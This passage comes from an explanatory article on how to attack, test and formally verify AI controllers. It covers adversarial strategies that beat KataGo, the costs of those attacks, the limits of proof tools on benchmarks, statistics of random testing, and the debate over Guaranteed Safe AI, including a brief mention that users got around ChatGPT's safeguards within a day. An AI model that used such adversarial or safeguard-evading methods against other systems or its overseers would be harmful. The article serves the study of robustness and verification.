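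The new adversaries mostly used rings that differed in size, shape or the stones inside them. A human who understands the original attack can defend against these versions about as easily as against the original. The network apparently learned to handle particular examples without learning the general principle.

KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of points on the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging groups that does not extend to large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program based on a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits but still lost 78% of games to a new adversary. At 512 visits, it also lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had trained only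 against KataGo.

The convolutional design is therefore not the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against itself may never face an opponent that builds these positions. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by using a different training method.

They judged the defences by three standards. A robust program should make no game-losing blunders that a human would avoid, require a lot of computing to attack, and be able to overcome its weaknesses by searching more. All three defended programs failed the first standard but did better on the other two, since the attacks needed more computing and some worked only when the program's search was limited.

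### Go programs since 2024

These win rates apply to networks from May 2024 or earlier. According to KataGo's training page, the project has since released much stronger networks, including a large new one in April 2026. The Go analysis service AI Sensei reports in its announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that KataGo has also released transformer-based networks.

The new networks may be harder to attack, but their ratings do not show this, because they come only from games between KataGo networks, which have similar training and could share the same weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues' experiment gives a reason to doubt that transformers alone will solve the problem, although their network was much weaker than KataGo's.

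In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked human player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start in each game, worth about 18 points. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* reports that Shin said beforehand that humans cannot beat AI in an even game. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) describes Shin's play in the deciding game as calm and focused on territory. Shin performed well, but this was ordinary Go with a head start, so the result provides little information about KataGo's resistance to attacks.

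A month later, Ke Jie, a Chinese professional with eight world titles, said in a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by playing confusing, apparently senseless moves. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), an article by a user of the Chinese news site, reports the remarks but gives no game records or program versions. It mentions wins in which the human gave the program nine stones. Pelrine had already won such games by 2023, so Ke Jie may have been describing the older results.

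### What the attacker can spend and see

The attacks required very different resources:

| Attack | Access to the agent | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Failure predictor | Choice of start condition, and records from the agent's training | Minutes to about an hour |
| Robot adversaries | Unlimited games against the victim | Less than 3% of the victim's training steps |
| Second KataGo adversary | Unlimited games, and the network's output for any position | 14% of KataGo's training |
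| Pelrine against the KataGo bot | Normal games, after studying the adversary's records | None during play |

The 14% in the third row is about 2,200 days of work for a single graphics processor, or six years. That much computation would deter many attackers, but only the first one has to do it. After Wang and colleagues published their games, other people learned the strategy and used it against several programs. Keeping a network secret also offers limited protection, because an attacker can develop a strategy on an open program and try it on a closed one.

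A successful attack proves that the agent can fail in the way the recorded game shows. The adversary's win rate measures how reliably that adversary causes the failure, not how often the agent fails in normal use. KataGo had been popular with players since 2019, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before their attack.

An unsuccessful attack proves much less than a successful one, because a different adversary may still win. After nine rounds of defence, Tseng and colleagues' separately trained adversary won only 4% of games against the defended network at 4,096 visits, and more training no longer helped. But the last adversary from the nine rounds, which had trained for longer and from a different starting point, won 42% of games against the same network at 16 times as many visits.

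Three of the intermediate networks from the nine rounds also seemed robust because their own adversaries won few games against them. The last adversary beat all three, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training. A report that an agent resisted attack should therefore state how much computing the adversary used, what access it had, how it was trained and how much the agent searched.

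Repeated games against one adversary do not settle whether a repaired network is still vulnerable. The original KataGo adversary lost 50 games in a row to the repaired network, but its successor won almost half of its games against that network.

*Position* (2025), a paper on the security of machine learning, describes a similar cycle in image recognition, where researchers defended against known attacks and others then found new attacks. The attacker has an advantage because one undefended weakness is enough. However, Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took few resources, and they suggest that training against enough different attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully.

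The difficulty is producing enough of them. In the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the defences, and nearly all the adversaries found versions of the same attack. In *GPT-Red* (2026), training language-model attackers and defenders together made the defenders more robust in tests they had not trained on, but these attackers also tended to settle on a few strategies.

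## What the cases share, and why proofs stop at small systems

The eight cases differ in most of the things that make a proof easy or hard:

| Case | State variables | Controller | Horizon | Requires | Result | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy Pong | 5 | Tree with 31 nodes | Unlimited | Rules of the game | Proof after a repair | Under 5 s |
| Quadrotor | 6 | Tree with 177 nodes | 6 s | Equations of motion | Proof | 84 s |
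| Cart-pole repair | 4 | Trees with up to 128 leaves | At least 92.7 steps on average | Equations of motion | Proof for part of the 200 steps | 180 s per check (median) |
| Logistics and robot navigation | Varies with the problem | Ensembles of 5 to 30 trees | Unlimited | Rules for every action | Mostly proofs | Seconds to hours |
| Drone team | 14 observed by each drone | Trees with about 1,800 tests | 200 steps | Grid rules and fitted probabilities | Probabilities for a fitted model | 52 min for five drones |
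| Automatic transmission | Not needed (the search varies 10 inputs) | Any | 20 s for AT1 | A simulator | Counterexamples | 1 to 473 simulations on average |
| ACAS Xu | 7 | 45 small networks | Whole encounter | Equations of motion | Counterexamples, and a proof for very fast drones | Under 1 min for most counterexamples, 32 min for the proof |
| Go | 361 board points | KataGo's network with tree search | Whole game | Games against the program | Winning attacks | 14% of KataGo's training |

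The figures for computing use come from different machines and years, so only large differences between them are meaningful. All the proofs about whole runs relied on written rules or equations, while the searches on the car and on KataGo used neither.

### Costs that grow with variables and steps

Suppose a verifier divides the range of each state variable into 100 cells and checks every combination. Cart-pole has four variables, which gives 100⁴, or 10⁸, combinations. The usual version of half-cheetah, the running robot whose tree Bastani and colleagues left unverified, has 17, which gives 10³⁴. At a billion combinations per second, checking cart-pole takes a tenth of a second and checking half-cheetah takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ years.

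Most verifiers avoid this computation by following only the states that runs can reach. When the start states span a narrow range, the states reached from them often do too, however many variables describe them. But these sets of states can split at a tree's thresholds, and can also grow.

A box with four variables has eight bounds, which take up 32 bytes at the precision that König and colleagues used. If each step splits one box in ten in two, a single box becomes about 190 million boxes after 200 steps, or 6 GB. If each step splits half of the boxes, there are about 640 million after 50 steps. Such growth used up the verifier's memory in most of the cart-pole repairs.

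Over-approximation errors also compound. If each step adds an extra 5% to a set's width, the set is about 11 times too wide after 50 steps and about 40 billion times too wide after 500. A controller that pulls nearby runs together can offset this growth, while an unstable system speeds it up.

The growth can be abrupt. *POLAR* (2021) tests several verification tools on a neural controller for a quadrotor with 12 state variables. Verisig 2.0 took more than five hours for the first three control steps, and at the fourth its error margins for the network's output reached 10¹⁵. NNV ran out of memory on the first step. The paper's own tool, POLAR, bounded the network's output more tightly and completed all 50 steps in 1,271 seconds.

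Memory also makes policies harder to verify. A recurrent network carries an internal state from one decision to the next, so a verifier has to track both this state and the machine's. Marzari and colleagues point out that the usual enclosures include internal states that no sequence of observations could produce, which leads to spurious counterexamples. They see a similar gap for transformers, because attention does not fit the piecewise-linear methods that many verifiers use.

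### Trees that lack the right test

Some tasks require comparing two variables, which an ordinary decision tree cannot do directly. Suppose a ball and a paddle can each be in any of 30 columns, and the tree must decide whether the ball is to the left of the paddle. If one leaf covered both "ball and paddle in column 4" and "ball and paddle in column 9", it would also cover a ball in column 4 with a paddle in column 9, where the answer is different. The tree therefore needs a separate leaf for each column the ball and paddle can share, which means at least 30 leaves for 30 columns and at least 300 for 300.

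If an engineer adds the difference between the two positions as an extra variable, the tree needs only one test. Farooq and Iqbal's hand-made features did this for the drones. But for a camera image, the useful variable might be the distance to a pedestrian, which another neural network usually has to estimate. A proof about the whole system must then cover that network too.

### What unlimited computing power would not supply

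A video game and a robot with a camera both involve pixels, but they pose different problems for a proof. Bastani and colleagues had no usable equations for Atari Pong, but the game's program defines every next state exactly. The Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of working memory, which allow 2¹⁰²⁴ states, so a computer with unlimited power could check them all. Go also has exact rules, so only the amount of computing required rules out a complete proof about KataGo.

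No program defines which images a robot's camera can produce in each state, yet a proof would have to account for all of them, including those with glare, rain or a dirty lens. More computing power does not provide this information. An engineer has to build a model of the camera and justify it with measurements.

People are also hard to model, but a proof doesn't always have to predict them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) suggests using a model that allows a set of possible human behaviours and a verifier that checks every one. For example, a model might let a pedestrian walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. The proof then holds for every pedestrian who stays within that limit. But after three seconds the pedestrian could be anywhere within six metres, so a car that must avoid all these positions may hardly be able to move in a busy street.

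Whether a controller is proved safe can depend on which behaviours the model allows. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results of an annual competition for verifying neural controllers in closed loops. In its VerticalCAS benchmark, the pilot can follow an advisory with different accelerations. For an aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, two tools proved ten seconds of safe separation if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, but found a violation if the pilot always picks the one that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder.

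It can also be hard to say what a proof should show. Cart-pole has a simple limit on the pole's angle, but the drone task in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) has no equally natural division into safe and unsafe states, so the researchers had to devise properties to check. Defining what to prove is much harder for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the harm may depend on many facts about the reader's situation, and that people disagree about borderline cases.

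Unlimited computing power would therefore remove some of the obstacles but not others:

| Obstacle | Would unlimited computing power remove it? |
|---|---|
| Too many combinations of values | Yes, if the range and precision are limited |
| Sets that split at thresholds | Yes, for a fixed number of steps |
| Over-approximation errors | Mostly, since smaller sets have smaller errors, but a run that just touches the safety limit may stay unresolved |
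| Very large trees | Yes, if the observed variables contain the necessary information |
| Unlimited time | Not in general, because the problem is undecidable even for trees with simple dynamics |
| No accurate model of the environment | No |
| No agreed formula for "safe" | No |

Marzari and colleagues also conclude that the difficulty is both conceptual and one of scale. Most methods they survey assume that the dynamics are known or closely approximated, and they found no standard benchmarks for properties of whole runs.

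### Are proofs only possible with few variables?

The common claim that proofs work only for low-dimensional systems is too simple. The logistics ensembles already show this, because a state with eight blocks needs at least eight variables, one for the position of each block. Those variables take only a limited number of values, however, which makes exact search possible. The 2026 competition provides a harder test, with continuous motion and neural controllers:

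| Benchmark | State variables | Decisions in the run | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | Proved |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | Counterexample |
| Rotating rigid body | 6 | 30 | Proved |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 500 | Proved for a smaller start set |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | Unsolved |

The quadrotor's network has three hidden layers of 64 neurons and must bring the drone to a target height within five seconds. The start set is fairly wide, with the three positions and three velocities each between −0.4 and 0.4. The other six variables, which describe the drone's orientation and rotation, start at exactly zero.

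A tool called CORA proved the property in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach also succeeded, but it divided the set of starting states into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach could prove it only when each of the six ranges was a hundred times narrower, which leaves 10⁻¹² of the original volume. All three tools analyzed the same 12 variables and the same controller, so the result depended on how tightly each tool enclosed the reachable states.

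Cart-pole was harder despite having only four variables. Its controller acts every 0.02 seconds and must hold the pole almost perfectly still between the eighth and tenth seconds, so the verifier has to follow 500 decisions. CORA could do this only with each range in the start set cut to 40% of its width, which leaves 2.6% of the volume. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that such frequent decisions make the over-approximation grow.

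Nobody has solved the docking benchmark, although its equations of motion are linear. The spacecraft's speed must stay below 0.2 metres per second plus an allowance that grows with its distance from the target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear limit. Another explanation is that the fastest and closest state in the start set is only about 0.007 metres per second below the limit, so even a small over-approximation crosses it. JuliaReach proved the property after halving the range of start velocities, which raises this margin to about 0.2 metres per second.

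Training also affects how easy a controller is to verify. In a robot navigation benchmark, two networks of the same size were trained for the same task, one on individual states and the other on whole sets of nearby states. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first network and 2.3 seconds to verify the set-trained one. JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained network. An engineer who plans for a proof before training can therefore verify more than one who starts with a finished controller.

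These systems are still small in other respects. None of the networks has more than 1,000 neurons or more than five hidden layers. The competition reused its 2025 benchmarks, and the four tools solved essentially the same ones as the year before, though JuliaReach became much faster on several. New methods are often first tested at a similar scale. Akinwande and colleagues tested theirs on three of the competition's systems, which have four to six variables, using networks of half, normal and double size.

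The number of variables alone is therefore a poor guide to how hard a proof will be. A proof is easier when the start set is narrow, the controller makes few decisions, and the runs stay well away from the safety limit.

### How much random testing can show

Testing avoids most of these costs because it follows one run at a time. Suppose each random run fails independently with probability p. The chance of seeing at least one failure in N runs is

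1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

One of König and colleagues' cart-pole trees failed from 12 of 100 million random start states, so its failure probability p is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ per episode. A test of 1,000 episodes would have only about a 0.012% chance of revealing a failure, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 25 million episodes. The estimate of p comes from only 12 failures, so the number of episodes needed could plausibly be anywhere from 14 million to 48 million.

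A simulator can run 25 million four-second episodes of cart-pole with little compute. Running them on a real machine would take more than three years without a break.

The limit of about 3/N on the failure rate after N clean runs, used earlier for the transmission, comes from the same formula. For small p, the chance that all N runs pass is about e^(−pN), which falls to 5% when pN is about 3. Neither the number of state variables nor the size of the controller appears in the formula, so testing can give a useful limit for systems far too large for a proof.

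The limit stops applying if conditions change after the test. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles without an intervention. Other drivers may later learn that such cars always give way and start to drive more aggressively around them. The earlier miles are then weaker evidence of the car's safety.

Directed search can find rare failures with far fewer runs. If a search narrows each of cart-pole's four variables to the right tenth of its range, the remaining region is 10,000 times smaller. If that region contains all the failing start states, its failure rate is 10,000 times higher, about 0.12%, and about 2,500 random runs there give a 95% chance of finding a failure.

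A guided search for counterexamples works only if the scores or earlier failures point towards the region where the controller fails. Uesato and colleagues could use earlier failures to guide their search because previous versions of their humanoid had failed in similar situations. If the score is flat everywhere except in a tiny failing region, the search may do no better than random sampling.

Sometimes an obvious guess is enough to find a violation. On the airplane benchmark, JuliaReach started from the highest allowed value of every variable and found one within seven control periods, in about two seconds. CORA first simulates random runs. If one breaks the rule, CORA follows that run with guaranteed bounds to rule out a numerical error. It attempts a proof only if the simulations find no violation.

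Some methods fall between testing and proof. Marzari and colleagues compare ways of mapping all inputs for which a network makes an unsafe decision. On a vertical collision-avoidance network, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while a probabilistic one found 90.5% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. An engineer can use such a map to see where to retrain the network, but not to certify the remaining inputs as safe, because the map misses 9.5% of the unsafe region.

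### Could proofs reach far larger AI systems?

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that powerful AI systems should come with quantitative guarantees, as aircraft and nuclear power plants must. Their proposal has three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's actions, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the predicted effects against the specification. A cart-pole proof has the same parts on a small scale, with the equations of motion as the world model, the limits on the pole and cart as the specification, and the program that computes the reachable set as the verifier.

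As an example of what testing can miss, they point out that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later helped reduce the rate to below 0.4% per decade.

In the proposal, the verifier can check what the AI produces instead of analysing a huge neural network. If an AI proposes a schedule for a power grid, for example, the verifier can test that schedule against a model of the grid, whatever the size of the AI. This approach relies more on the world model being accurate.

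Dalrymple and colleagues include a simple calculation of what model errors do to a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the model has a 0.1% probability of error at each step, a proof covering 200 steps guarantees its result with a probability of only about 82%. Proofs covering more steps therefore need more accurate models as well as more computing.

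Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that sufficiently accurate models are out of reach for the most serious threats. Engineers verified the software of the lander that carried the Perseverance rover but had no proof that it would land safely on Mars. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the risk of a failed Mars mission, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk. Bridge engineers also work with estimates and safety margins, which weakens the comparison between bridge engineering and proofs.

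Dickson's main example is DNA synthesis, where Dalrymple and colleagues hope to prove that a machine cannot produce certain pathogens. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

One of Dalrymple's co-authors replied, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, that safety does not require an exact prediction. A verifier could check whether any of the virus's proteins can help it enter a human cell and reject every sequence for which it cannot rule this out. This rule would also block some useful gene therapies, just as an over-approximation sometimes reports a spurious counterexample. The check is a much smaller problem than simulating a body, but is still beyond current methods and covers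 only harm that depends on entering a cell.

The reply also describes a way to manage with short proofs, in which a backup controller stands by while a more capable one operates. The verifier only has to show that the backup could still bring the machine to safety after the next two steps. If it cannot show this, the backup takes over. The long-term proof then has to cover the backup, which can be much simpler than the main controller. König and colleagues note the drawback that such safeguards must be provably safe themselves and stay in place for as long as the machine operates.

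Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, raises two further objections in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Even a small language model has billions of parameters, far too many for current verification tools. If the model's outputs are checked instead, someone must still show that the world model used for the check matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort identifying specific threats.

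The two sides are closer on some points than their papers' titles suggest. Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one method among several. The reply to the critics concedes that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. It recommends starting with well-understood systems such as power grids and supply chains.

A few researchers argue that general guarantees are mathematically impossible. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) defines a system as safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume it is safe, and general if it always matches or exceeds human ability. The paper proves that no system can be all three. That combination is very demanding, and an engineer may need only a limit on what a system does in one setting.

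CSER, a University of Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, answered an earlier argument of this kind in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*. No method can settle every case, as with decision trees over unlimited time, but some programs are easy to predict, such as one that prints one sentence and stops.

### What AI-written proofs change

Part of the work of verification is finding proofs, and AI has quickly reduced that work. In a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a person with a PhD by 2026, and it now does. Willison (2026) describes how OpenAI used an internal model to solve ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science whose main results had not advanced for at least a decade.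 Each solution cost less than $2,000, and OpenAI published proofs in Lean, a language in which a small program can check every step. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that another system, AxiomProver, has produced complete Lean proofs for open research problems in about 24 hours without human help.

Software verification has also progressed. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) describes how a general-purpose AI rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved the new code correct for every possible input, which testing cannot do because there are infinitely many inputs. As with a distilled tree, users benefit from the proof only if they switch to the new version.

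A verifier that tracks boxes of states has more work to do with every split, while a mathematical argument can cover infinitely many states at once, as the argument about the returning ball did in toy Pong. An AI good at finding such arguments might prove properties that make box-based tools run out of memory. It could also write controllers as ordinary code with a proof attached, which Dalrymple and colleagues suggest as an alternative to neural networks. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such code can match machine learning at the tasks where machine learning is strongest.

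Compression is a favourable case, though. Correctness is easy to define, because unpacking a compressed file must return the original, and the programming language determines exactly what the code does. The zlib proof didn't need a model of human behaviour or a definition of harm. Dickson expected AI to help with theorem proving but thought modelling the world and defining harm would be harder.

Omohundro proposes designing systems so that their safety can be proved, starting with software, cryptography and computer hardware. A critic accepted that this could protect a program from attack, but doubted that anyone could prove the program harms nothing else. A harmless-looking series of requests might trigger an unknown bug in a database somewhere on the internet, and a proof that rules this out would need a model of that database.
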